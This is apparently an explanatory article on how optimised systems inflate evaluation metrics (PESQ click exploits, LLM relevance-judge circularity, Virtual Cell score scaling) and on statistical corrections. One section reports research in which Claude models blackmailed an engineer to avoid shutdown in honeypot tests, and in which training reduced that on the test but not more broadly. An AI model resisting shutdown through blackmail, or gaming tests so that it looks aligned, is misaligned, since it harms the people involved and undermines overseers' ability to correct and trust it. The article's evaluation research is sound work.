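Speech enhancement systems remove noise and other damage from recordings of speech. Researchers usually evaluate them with PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a 2001 standard for testing telecommunication systems. PESQ predicts a recording's mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating listeners would give it. It needs the clean original for comparison. It matches the two recordings in loudness and timing, converts both into a form that imitates human hearing, adds up the differences across frequencies and over time, and turns the total into a predicted rating.

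In *The PESQetarian*, De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of a neural network to maximise PESQ and another only to make the sound wave match the clean original. The table compares the output of both with the untouched noisy recordings.

| Output | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS | ESTOI | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recordings | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 0.79 | 8.3% |
| Network trained to match the original | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 0.87 | 7.6% |
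| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 | 0.84 | 8.5% |

POLQA is the official successor to PESQ. DNSMOS predicts listeners' ratings without using the clean original, ESTOI estimates intelligibility, and the word errors are those a speech recogniser makes.

The PESQetarian's PESQ score of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art, but ten audio experts rated its output worst of all, below the noisy recordings, probably because of the high-pitched sounds it had added. The problem also showed up in the POLQA and DNSMOS scores, but not in ESTOI, which rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The words may in fact have been easier to make out, as the higher ESTOI score implied, but anyone who had held out only ESTOI would have taken that score as support for a system that was unpleasant to listen to.

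The researchers trained another version to raise PESQ while distorting the sound wave as much as possible. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They then added only the click, changing the first sample of each noisy recording to 666 without removing any noise. The average PESQ score rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard in June 2024.

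The click works because PESQ measures loudness by summing the squares of all the samples, so one enormous sample dominates the sum. PESQ then adjusts the level of the whole recording wrongly and underestimates the noise. The click itself isn't penalized, because later steps multiply the first sample by zero. De Oliveira and colleagues fixed this with a loudness measure that is less sensitive to extreme values, and the scores still correlated at 0.973 with ordinary PESQ. The fix would not have stopped the PESQetarian, which doesn't use the click.

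In another test, they directly adjusted the audio samples of six recordings to raise an approximation of PESQ that is easier to optimise. Real PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. For some recordings, real PESQ eventually began to fall while the approximation kept improving. A second implementation of the same metric can therefore reveal a little overoptimisation, but here real PESQ missed most of it.

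### Many metrics and a listening test

The URGENT challenges are a series of shared tasks in speech enhancement. In 2024 the organisers ranked teams on twelve automatic metrics and a listening test, and calculated each team's final position from all thirteen ranks.

*Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Zhang, Saijo et al., 2025) reports that a team called T17 came first on DNSMOS and second on NISQA, two metrics that don't use the clean original. T17 would have won if the organisers had averaged ranks on those two metrics alone. But a speech recogniser got only 41% of the words right on T17's output, compared with 62% on the noisy recordings, and listeners placed it 18th of 23 entries. Overall, T17 finished 17th. It is unclear whether the team had optimised for either metric. The organisers had used DNSMOS to filter the training data they gave every team, much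 as WMT supplied CometKiwi scores.

The same results make POLQA's success against the PESQetarian more surprising. PESQ and POLQA ranked each of the 23 entries within two places of each other. From those ranks, organisers could reasonably have dismissed POLQA as a near copy of PESQ and useless as a held-out metric. Yet the PESQetarian raised the PESQ score and ruined the POLQA score, because it exploited faults that POLQA doesn't share. A strong correlation across ordinary systems can therefore lead organisers to underestimate how useful a held-out metric is, as well as to overestimate how safe it is.

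In 2025, the listening test itself missed a serious fault, the replacement of the speaker's sounds with plausible but wrong ones. Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* that this can happen with generative enhancement systems, which produce new speech instead of only filtering the recording. Listeners rated each clip without hearing the original, so they could not check what the speaker had said.

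One generative system had the second-highest average listener rating of the 13 systems listed (3.34, compared with 3.39 for the best) and the highest DNSMOS and NISQA scores, but the combined ranking put it 13th. Its PESQ score was 1.33, hardly above the 1.31 of the noisy recordings. Levenshtein phone similarity compares the speech sounds in the output with those in the original. The system's Chinese output scored 0.56 on this metric, below the 0.59 of the noisy recordings, although listeners gave that output the second-highest rating.

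Nobody could have used the listeners' ratings as a metric during development, but those ratings missed the same errors as DNSMOS and NISQA because all three depended only on how the output sounded. Human evaluation is independent of a metric's errors only if the annotators have the information needed to notice those errors.

*ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers used 13 automatic metrics to select the best six of 23 systems, and that listeners decided the final order. The listeners rated single recordings and compared recordings in pairs.

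In the same year, WMT stopped using automatic scores to choose systems for human evaluation. URGENT has a better reason to keep them than WMT did, because several of its metrics measure whether the output preserves the speaker's words and would probably eliminate a system like the generative one from 2025. The disadvantage is that listeners will never hear a good system that the metrics underrate.

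### When a search judge is also a ranker

Assessors traditionally evaluate a search system by reading the documents it returns and marking how relevant each is to the query. UMBRELA instead prompts GPT-4o to grade each passage. The organisers of a 2024 task at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) ranked 75 entries with UMBRELA and again with human judgements. They found a Kendall's τ of 0.89 between the two rankings and concluded that UMBRELA could replace the assessors.

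Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, argue that judging relevance and ranking documents are the same task. If a team reranks its search results by an LLM's grades and the organisers then treat the same LLM's grades as the correct answers, this is direct metric interference, which search researchers call circularity.

Clarke's team had entered a system designed to demonstrate the danger. It pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary rankings, then used GPT-4o to grade them and compare the best ones in pairs. The entry placed fifth under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the human assessors' grades. The team had used an older prompt, not UMBRELA's, so keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret would not have protected the evaluation.

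After the competition, Clarke and Dietz re-sorted the results in every entry by their UMBRELA grades. The results improved according to human judges, so developers have a good reason to use such a reranker. But UMBRELA's grades were much too high. On NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 with human ones. The agreement between the UMBRELA and human rankings of the top 60 systems fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, with seven of the ten pairs in the wrong order in UMBRELA's ranking.

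The fall in agreement is weaker evidence of bias than the inflated scores are. Applying one reranker to every system makes the systems more alike, so even an unbiased judge would have had more trouble ordering them. People had also judged only 27 of the 301 queries. UMBRELA's agreement with people on the best 20 systems was already low before the re-sorting, at 0.51, and fell to 0.44 after it.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) collect problems of this kind in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* and propose a safeguard for each. One is to reserve an LLM, or a family of LLMs, for evaluation, though they warn that some bias may remain because different models learn from overlapping text. They consider it safer to have several LLMs vote and to exclude any judge related to the system being scored. In a competition, however, different panels would then score different teams, and a team could gain or lose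 because its panel was more or less lenient than the others.

They also recommend hiding the judge's identity and prompt, changing judges periodically, and keeping some human judgements. Their larger proposal is a yearly competition in which some teams enter search systems, others enter LLM judges, and others alter documents to try to fool both. Human assessors would check the results, which would provide human ratings of optimised output, the kind of data Pombal and colleagues found missing in translation.

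*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to use a judge from another model family. Eight rerankers from three families each judged all eight. Each judge tended to score itself highest, followed by other models in its family. But the monoT5 and RankLLaMA families also scored each other well above the third family, Rank1, whose models write out their reasoning before they decide. Some of these judges rated Rank1 little better than BM25, a standard keyword search, although in the 2019 test data the smallest Rank1 model scored 0.402 with human labels and BM25 scored 0.248. Organisers who held out RankLLaMA as the judge would therefore have favoured a team that used monoT5 over one that used Rank1.

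Keeping evaluation questions secret offers limited protection if an LLM can guess them. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a TREC task in which systems write reports with citations. Assessors wrote a secret list of questions that a good report should answer, and an LLM checked each report against the list. The researchers' system, Crucible, generates its own questions about a topic and writes sentences to answer them. For a report on lawsuits against Bayer, it guessed one of the secret questions, about how much a court had ordered the company to pay a particular man.

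To see how bad the problem could get, the researchers gave Crucible all the secret questions and the judge's prompts. It then scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures. The researchers compared one of the resulting reports with an ordinary Crucible report and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. One pair of reports is weak evidence, but it shows no sign of the enormous improvement that the scores suggest.

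Results from TREC 2025 suggest the same problem. When Crucible removed any citation that failed the automatic judge's check, its citation score from that judge rose from 0.83 to 0.99, and different versions of the system all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a separate TREC task, where people checked the citations, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different, but they varied much more between methods when people did the checking.

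### Three metrics for a virtual cell

In the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, teams had to predict how the activity of a cell's genes changes when researchers suppress one of them. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes how the three official metrics worked out:

- The differential expression score measured whether a team had identified the genes that became more or less active.
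- The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measured whether each prediction was closer to the true result of its own experiment than to the results of other experiments.
- The mean absolute error measured how far off the predictions were for all genes.

Almost every model had a larger mean absolute error than a baseline that predicted the average cell. The scoring formula did not penalise results worse than this baseline, so teams concentrated on the other two metrics.

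One team published an analysis showing that larger predictions scored better on PDS. To see why, consider an invented example with two genes, where the true change is (4, −4) in one experiment and (0.2, 0.3) in another, weaker one. A team predicts (0.5, −0.5) for the first experiment, which is the right direction but far too small. PDS adds up the absolute differences across genes, so the prediction is 7 away from the correct result and only 1.1 away from the wrong one. If the team multiplies its prediction by 10, the distances become 2 and 10.1, and the prediction is now closer to the correct result.

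Multiplying the original prediction by 1,000 works too. The distances are then 992 and 1,000.1, so the match is still correct although the prediction is absurd. In general, for a prediction v multiplied by a large number s, the distance to a true result t is

Σ |s·v − t| = s Σ |v| − Σ sign(v)·t

where the sums run over all genes. The first term on the right is the same for every experiment, so the match depends only on whether the prediction has the right signs. The mean absolute error would normally have punished such inflated predictions, but it no longer affected the ranking.

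The third-placed team scaled its predictions to raise PDS. The runner-up noticed that PDS counted about twice as much as the differential expression score and designed its model accordingly. The winner trained on a combination of all three metrics, with little weight on the mean absolute error. None of this broke the rules, and Arc says teams still needed real biological signal to do well on differential expression.

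The organisers thought it would be unfair to change the scoring substantially during the competition. Instead they added a Generalist Prize of $100,000, equal to the first prize, for which they ranked the 50 best entries on the three official metrics and four others. The prize went to Altos Labs, which was not among the top three.

The wider panel clearly changed the result, but it was only partly independent. It included the metrics that teams had optimised, and an entry had to do well on those to be considered. Arc had already used the other four to evaluate its own model, so they were not secret. Some of them are correlations, which stay the same when a team multiplies every prediction by the same number, so they neither rewarded nor penalised scaling. All seven metrics used the same experimental data, and no separate test measured which model would be more useful to a biologist.

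Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* announced six metrics for the main ranking, explaining that a narrow score "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". The organisers also held back three cell lines from the live leaderboard. Entrants still know the metrics, so hiding this data would not close a loophole like the one in PDS.

### Training a model to pass a test of its behaviour

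Anthropic tests its Claude models with honeypots, fictional dilemmas that each offer a tempting but unethical option. In one, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option 22% of the time on average across three honeypots.

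They first trained on about 10,000 invented scenarios similar to those in the test, each with a response in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

By that measure, the researchers had almost solved the problem. But training on the honeypots had not improved the results of their automated audits, which look for a much wider range of misbehaviour. A quite different dataset, in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the assistant for advice, produced the same improvement on the honeypots with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million. The model trained on it also had the best overall audit result of the models compared.

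Two training methods looked equally good on the test the researchers were trying to improve, but the audits, which served as a held-out measure, showed that only one had made the model behave better more generally.

A hidden set of honeypots could not have shown this. The training scenarios were newly written, so the fall from 22% to 1% was already measured on scenarios the model had not trained on. More unseen honeypots would only have tested again whether the model resists temptation in this kind of story. The audits covered other situations and other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's released models fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better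 evidence.

Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri, its automated auditing tool, as only proxies for real-world misalignment. Claude models wrote and revised much of the training data, so a related model scoring the audits could share their preferences. The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets, and if they use the audits to choose among them, the audits become a development metric.

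### How different does the measure have to be?

The following table sets the optimised measures beside others that the developers had not optimised.

| Optimised measure | Other measure | Relation between the two | Did it expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | POLQA | Official successor, same purpose | Yes |
| PESQ | ESTOI | Same reference recording, different quality | No |
| GPT-4o's relevance grades | UMBRELA | Same model, different prompt | No |
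| GPT-4o's relevance grades | Human assessors | Different judge, same question | Yes |
| PDS and differential expression | Seven-metric panel | Includes both, same experimental data | Partly |
| Invented honeypots | Unseen honeypots | Same kind of scenario | No |
| Invented honeypots | Automated audits | Other situations and behaviour | Yes |

Held-out measures very similar to the metric they were checking mostly failed, but less similar ones did not always succeed. POLQA resembles PESQ more than ESTOI does, yet only POLQA exposed the PESQetarian. The URGENT listeners were less like DNSMOS than any program could be, yet they failed to notice that some speech sounds were wrong. In each case, the measure worked if its score depended on whatever the system had damaged or neglected. Organisers can't know in advance what that will be, so they should focus less on the number of metrics and more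 on choosing ones that use different information, such as one that compares the output with the original and one that doesn't.

A very different measure may stay flat even when an improvement is real, because the improvement is narrow. Training on honeypots made Claude less likely to blackmail people in such scenarios, and the audit results are consistent with that. They count against the method only because Anthropic wanted the model to behave better everywhere. Organisers of a shared task would have to decide beforehand how widely an improvement should carry over. Otherwise, a team could fairly complain that the held-out measure tested something the team was never asked to do.

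## Can scores be corrected when no independent metric exists?

If organisers have only metrics that share errors with the ones teams optimised, they can still try to estimate how much a score is inflated and subtract that amount. They can estimate the inflation by comparing the score with other metrics or by having people rate some of the translations.

### Predicting an uninflated score

Pombal and colleagues developed a correction called MINTADJUST that needs no human ratings. It relies on their finding that selecting translations with COMET changes how COMET relates to other metrics. For ordinary translations, a given set of CometKiwi, MetricX and chrF scores usually goes with a certain COMET score. After selection, COMET tends to be higher than the other scores would suggest, and MINTADJUST treats the excess as inflation. The method has three steps:

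1. Collect translations from one or more systems that the interfering metric did not shape, and score them with that metric and several others.
2. Train a regression model to predict the interfering metric's score for each translation from the other scores.
3. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and replace the interfering metric's scores with the model's predictions.

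In their experiments, Pombal and colleagues used predictions for every system in the ranking, so that the affected system was not the only one with adjusted scores.

Each language pair has its own regression model, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts translations into groups using up to four yes-or-no tests, such as whether the CometKiwi score is above 75. The tree's prediction for a translation is the average COMET score of the training translations in the same group, and the forest averages the predictions of all its trees.

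An invented example with four training translations and two input metrics shows how this works.

| Translation from an unaffected system | CometKiwi | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 88 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 84 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 82 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 78 |

A system that reranks with COMET now produces a translation with a COMET score of 90, a CometKiwi score of 80 and a chrF score of 40. The second training translation has the same CometKiwi and chrF scores, so the model predicts a COMET score of 84 and lowers the original 90 by six points.

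But suppose that COMET and CometKiwi both overrate formal wording, and that this raised the translation's CometKiwi score from 70 to 80. Without that increase, the prediction would have been 78, so MINTADJUST has removed only half of the inflation. It can also remove too much. If chrF is low only because a good translation is freely worded, part of the six points was a real improvement.

The training itself tends to favour input metrics that share the interfering metric's bias. In the model used earlier to show the effect of keeping the best of twenty candidates, M₁ and M₂ share an error S and M₃ does not. The best linear prediction of M₁ from the other two is

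0.625 M₂ + 0.25 M₃

M₂ gets two and a half times the weight of M₃ because it helps predict the shared error as well as the quality. When a team selects with M₁, M₂ rises by 1.98 and M₃ by 1.32, so the prediction rises by 1.57. An ordinary improvement of one point in quality would raise the prediction by 0.875, so the corrected score makes the improvement look like 1.57 / 0.875 = 1.79 points, when it is really 1.32. The corrected figure is much closer than the 2.64 that M₁ shows without correction, but a plain average of M₂ and M₃ would be closer still, at 1.65.

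### What organisers would have to know

MINTADJUST can correct a score only if organisers know which metric shaped the system, and the team may not know this either. If a team optimised for several metrics, none of them is an unbiased input for correcting the others.

The method also needs translations from unaffected systems. For their main test, Pombal and colleagues trained the forest on the output of Tower-v2 without MBR decoding. This output was free only of direct interference, because Unbabel had used metrics to filter the model's training data. Organisers will often lack such output, because teams usually submit only their final translations. Organisers can instead train the forest on translations from other systems. Pombal and colleagues got nearly the same result with translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

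Finally, the correction requires that selection distorted the input metrics less than it distorted the interfering metric. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs will be biased too, and hope that using many of them will reduce the bias. This works if the metrics have different biases, but not if they all overrate the same wording.

A random forest also can't predict a score higher than the highest group average in its training data. If the affected system really translates better than the systems in that data, the correction will remove part of its lead.

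### How well did it work?

Pombal and colleagues tested the method on Tower-v2's WMT24 output, which had been selected using COMET. They again used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) to compare each ranking with the human ranking in 11 translation directions. The input metrics were chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.

| Scores used for the ranking | SPA, all rivals | SPA, three strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
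| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| AutoRank-Ins | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetaMetrics-MT | 0.8080 | 0.6506 |

MetaMetrics-MT also combines the scores of other metrics, but it learns to predict human ratings rather than COMET scores. It did worse than MINTADJUST, even though it was trained on human ratings from the previous year.

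Against all of Tower's rivals, the MINTADJUST correction improved COMET's average accuracy by only 0.0001. MINTADJUST did better than COMET in seven translation directions, the same in two and worse in two. Accuracy rose from 0.548 to 0.602 in English to Japanese but fell from 0.814 to 0.715 in English to Ukrainian. Tower had between 10 and 18 rivals in each direction, so one or two reversed comparisons would cause a drop about as large as the Ukrainian one. Without English to Ukrainian, the average gain would be 0.010.

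The results against the three strongest rivals are more encouraging, with MINTADJUST doing at least as well as COMET in every translation direction. But about 60% of the gain comes from Japanese to Chinese, where accuracy rose from 0.218 to 0.266. Both figures are far below 0.5, the minimum for a metric that never favours either system, so the corrected scores still ranked Tower above rivals that people preferred, with only slightly less confidence. The same is true of English to Japanese, where accuracy rose from 0.301 to 0.316.

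Pombal and colleagues got a much better result, 0.8656 accuracy against all rivals, when they used only reference-based input metrics and trained the forest on all the other systems in the competition. This was the best of 18 combinations of inputs and training systems, all tested on the same affected system and the same human scores, so some of the gain is probably luck. But reference-based inputs gave the best result with each of the three choices of training systems, so luck doesn't explain all of it. With only QE metrics as inputs, accuracy was 0.8199 every time, lower than with no correction.

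The reference-based inputs may have done well because they included BLEU and chrF, which usually fall when a system selects with a learned metric. Their errors could have offset some of the inflation in the other three inputs, BLEURT, xCOMET and MetricX. If so, the same settings might not suit a system that had optimised chrF or an LLM judge. Some of the training systems may also have been affected, since in the earlier comparison with human scores, Pombal and colleagues identified only four rivals as certain not to have used COMET.

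All of these results come from one system, one interfering metric and one year's human evaluation. The 11 directions are not independent tests, because the same model produced all the translations and the same metric selected them. Before relying on the correction, organisers would need to see it work on systems optimised for other metrics and by other methods, such as reinforcement learning.

### Averaging the metrics

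AutoRank-Ins is a simpler method from the same paper, and organisers can use it without knowing which metric a team optimised. It rescales each metric's scores for individual translations to a range from 1 to the total number of translations. It then averages the metrics' scores for each translation, and averages those results across each system's translations. The original AutoRank averaged each metric over a whole system before rescaling.

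The original AutoRank and AutoRank-Ins both only stretch and shift the scores, so a system's final score is a weighted sum of its average scores on the different metrics, and only the weights differ between the two methods. Suppose the system averages range from 80 to 84 on metric X and from 40 to 60 on metric Y. The original AutoRank stretches these two ranges to the same length, so one point on X counts as much as five on Y. AutoRank-Ins instead uses the ranges of scores for single translations. If those run from 20 to 100 on X and from 0 to 100 on Y, one point on X counts as much as only 1.25 on Y. A metric that barely separates the systems therefore has less influence on the ranking under AutoRank-Ins than under the original AutoRank.

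AutoRank-Ins beat AutoRank by 0.028 against Tower's strongest rivals, but there was almost no difference between them against all rivals. With reference-based metrics only, AutoRank-Ins reached 0.8457 against all rivals. Its gain over uncorrected COMET was nearly half of MINTADJUST's best gain, and it doesn't require training or identifying the interfering metric.

Averaging metrics reduces the errors specific to each one but not the errors they share. With ten metrics like M₂ in the earlier model, the variance of the separate errors falls from 0.5 to 0.05, while the variance of the shared error S stays at 0.5. The average correlates with quality at 0.80, compared with 0.71 for one metric, so it looks clearly better when organisers test it on ordinary systems. But if a team selects with M₁, the average still rises by 1.98 when quality improves by only 1.32, the same as M₂ alone.

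Adding a weak metric can also make an average less accurate. When Kanojia and colleagues combined MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET, the combination had a τ of 0.26 with the 2025 human ranking of systems, compared with 0.29 for MetricX alone. When they fitted weights to the human scores, xCOMET's weight was slightly negative (−0.07). Organisers would need human ratings to find such weights.

### Using people to correct the metric

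If organisers can afford some human ratings, they can measure a metric's error directly. They score every translation automatically, have people rate a random sample, and subtract the metric's average error on the sample from its average score on the rest. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest form and proves that it is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over repeated samples:

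estimated quality = average metric score − average of (metric score − human rating)

The first average covers the unrated translations and the second covers the rated sample.

In this invented example, two systems each translate 2,000 passages. System A reranked its output with a metric related to the organisers' metric, and System B did not. People rate both systems' translations of the same 200 randomly chosen passages.

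| | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, 200 passages | 78.0 | 80.4 | −2.4 |
| Metric, same 200 passages | 85.5 | 82.4 | 3.1 |
| Metric, other 1,800 passages | 86.0 | 82.0 | 4.0 |

The metric overrates System A by 85.5 − 78.0 = 7.5 points and System B by 82.4 − 80.4 = 2.0 points. The corrected scores are 86.0 − 7.5 = 78.5 for A and 82.0 − 2.0 = 80.0 for B. The correction turns A's 4.0-point lead into a 1.5-point lead for B.

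Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the method to comparisons between translation systems. Their estimator can be written as

D = H + λ(Mᵤ − Mᵣ)

where H is the average difference between the two systems' human ratings, Mᵣ is the average difference in their metric scores on the rated passages, and Mᵤ is the same on the unrated ones. The weight λ sets how much the metric can move the human result. With λ = 1, the example gives −2.4 + (4.0 − 3.1) = −1.5, as before. With λ = 0.3, it gives −2.13, and with λ = 0 organisers would be using only the human ratings.

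Metric interference does not bias the result under this formula. If reranking adds five points to System A's metric score on every passage, Mᵤ and Mᵣ both rise by five and D stays the same. If the inflation varies between passages, a random sample will still, on average, be inflated as much as the rest of the test set. Organisers therefore don't need to know which metric a team used or how the team used it.

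The sample must be random, and teams must not know in advance which passages people will rate. For example, organisers could not simply apply the formula to the WMT25 ratings, because they had used chrF to choose which texts annotators scored, and a metric's error could differ on the rest.

### How many ratings does a metric save?

Gao and colleagues choose the λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible:

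λ = Cov(human difference, metric difference) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(metric difference))

Here L is the number of rated passages and U the number of unrated ones. If the metric differences tell organisers nothing about the human ones, λ is close to zero and the metric has almost no effect. With this λ, the share of human ratings that organisers save is

r² × U / (L + U)

where r is the correlation between the human and metric differences across passages. With 200 rated and 1,800 unrated passages and a correlation of 0.35, they save 0.1225 × 0.9 = 11%. The 200 ratings are then as informative as about 225 would be without the metric. If organisers have as many rated passages as unrated ones, the saving is only half of r².

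Gao and colleagues tested this on six datasets from WMT22 to WMT24. They repeatedly drew between 20 and 200 passages with human scores and 800 without, and compared the estimates with the human result for the full dataset. When they used only GEMBA, an LLM judge, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true human difference about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

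The best metric for each dataset would save between 9.3% and 18.6% of the ratings if there were many more unrated passages than rated ones. The earlier comparison of plain and reranked translations needed about 485 rated passages for a standard error of one point, and these savings would reduce that to between 395 and 440. The best metric varied by dataset. CometKiwi saved the most for English to Chinese in 2023, at 18.6%, but it saved only 2.5% for Czech to Ukrainian in 2024, where MetricX-24 saved 12.4%.

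Current LLM judges should save more. In the 2026 metrics task, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached a correlation of 0.736 with human scores on single passages, which would suggest a saving of 54% (the correlation squared). But this correlation pools all pairs of systems, so it partly reflects how easy it is to tell strong systems from weak ones. In the English to Chinese data, CometKiwi's pooled correlation of 0.60 would suggest a saving of 36%, nearly double the 18.6% that Gao and colleagues calculated within pairs. Optimisation could reduce the saving further if the metric's scores correlate less with human ratings on reranked translations.

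Noise in the human ratings also limits the saving. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used an early version of the same method on summaries and answers to questions, and reduced the cost of annotation by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased estimator using the same metric and ratings could guarantee greater precision. The number of ratings needed falls by a factor of

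(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is the metric's correlation with noise-free human scores and γ is the variance from annotator noise divided by the variance in real quality. In their ratings of the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1. Even a perfect metric would then only halve the number of ratings, and a metric with a correlation of 0.5 would save 12.5%.

When annotators corrected the summaries instead of scoring them, and the researchers counted the edits, γ fell to 0.36. With the same metric, the lower γ would raise the saving to 18%. But correcting a summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for scoring it.

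Organisers also have to be careful with very small samples. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 rated passages and two equally good systems, the standard statistical test wrongly indicated that one system was better up to 12.3% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The error rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which compares the result with results produced by randomly changing signs.

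Using the same passages for both systems also reduces the variance of the corrected estimates. With different passages for each system, the variance was 11% to 167% higher on average, depending on the dataset. Dynamic sampling has a drawback here because it leaves fewer passages that people have rated for both systems.

### Why each system needs its own ratings

Organisers could try to save money by estimating the metric's error once and subtracting it from every system's score. In the example with 2,000 passages, the metric's average error over the two systems is 4.75 points. Subtracting that from both scores leaves System A four points ahead, as before. Subtracting the same amount from every score can bring the scores closer to human ratings without changing the ranking.

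With judges that mark answers right or wrong, a shared correction can even increase the bias. The usual formula for correcting such a judge is

true share right = (share marked right + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

where q₁ is the share of right answers that the judge marks right and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

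Suppose two systems each answer 60% of questions correctly. The judge marks 90% of each system's right answers as right. It catches 80% of System B's wrong answers but only 60% of System A's, because A has learned to make wrong answers convincing. The judge will therefore mark 70% of A's answers and 62% of B's as right, giving A a false lead of 8 points. If organisers estimate the judge's error rates from B's answers and use them to correct both scores, B's score becomes 60%, which is correct, but A's becomes (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 71%, which widens the false lead to 11 points. Using the judge's error rates on A's answers would have corrected A's score to (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 60%.

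Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind between two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering exam questions. On biology questions, a judge built on Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the figures were 0.09 and 0.38. The differences were much smaller in mathematics. Nobody had optimised either model for these judges, so organisers can't assume equal error rates even for systems that weren't optimised for the metric.

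In simulations where J differed between two models by 0.3, a shared correction gave estimates further from the true difference than the judge's raw scores. In one of the exam subjects, it ranked the worse model higher with confidence. Separate corrections avoided this bias, although they were sometimes imprecise when the judge was poor. Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before sharing a correction. That check requires human labels for every model, so organisers avoid much less labelling by sharing.

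*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) takes an approach between a shared correction and a separate one. Its method, CaLLM, adjusts an LLM judge's confidence to match how often people agree with the judge, both overall and within many groups of answers. For example, it can reduce a judge's overconfidence in answers by models from its own family. It can also reduce biases that nobody has listed, if a numerical representation of the answers captures them. In tests on pairs of answers, CaLLM made the judges more accurate and better calibrated. But a system that has learned a new way to exploit the judge might not resemble any group in the calibration data, and organisers would still need human ratings of its output to check whether the correction worked.

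### Choosing a correction

| Method | What organisers need | Cost | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRank-Ins | Several reasonably good metrics | Running the metrics | Error that the metrics share |
| MINTADJUST | The name of the interfering metric and translations from unaffected systems | Running the metrics and training a small model | Error that the input metrics share with the interfering one |
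| One shared human correction | Human ratings for at least one system | One set of ratings | Inflation that differs between systems |
| CaLLM | Human preferences that cover the relevant biases | A set of ratings that organisers can reuse | New biases missing from that set |
| Prediction-powered evaluation | A random sample of human ratings for every system | 81% to 91% of the ratings that purely human evaluation needs, with the best metrics of 2022 to 2024 | Bias in the human ratings, and imprecision with small samples |

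If organisers have no annotators for a language, their only options are AutoRank-Ins and MINTADJUST. MINTADJUST is worth trying if one team has reranked with one known metric. AutoRank-Ins is more practical if many teams have each used several metrics, especially if it includes metrics that use different information.

Prediction-powered evaluation is the only method in the table that corrects every kind of metric interference, but it corrects scores towards annotators' ratings. If annotators give extra points for formal wording, the corrected scores will have the same bias. The method also makes human evaluation somewhat cheaper but does not replace it. With 40 systems and 200 passages each, organisers would still need 8,000 ratings per language pair.

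Organisers can also use AutoRank-Ins or MINTADJUST scores as the metric in prediction-powered evaluation. If the correction brings the scores closer to human judgement, organisers will need fewer human ratings. If it fails, they will save fewer ratings, but the human sample will still prevent the error from biasing the result.
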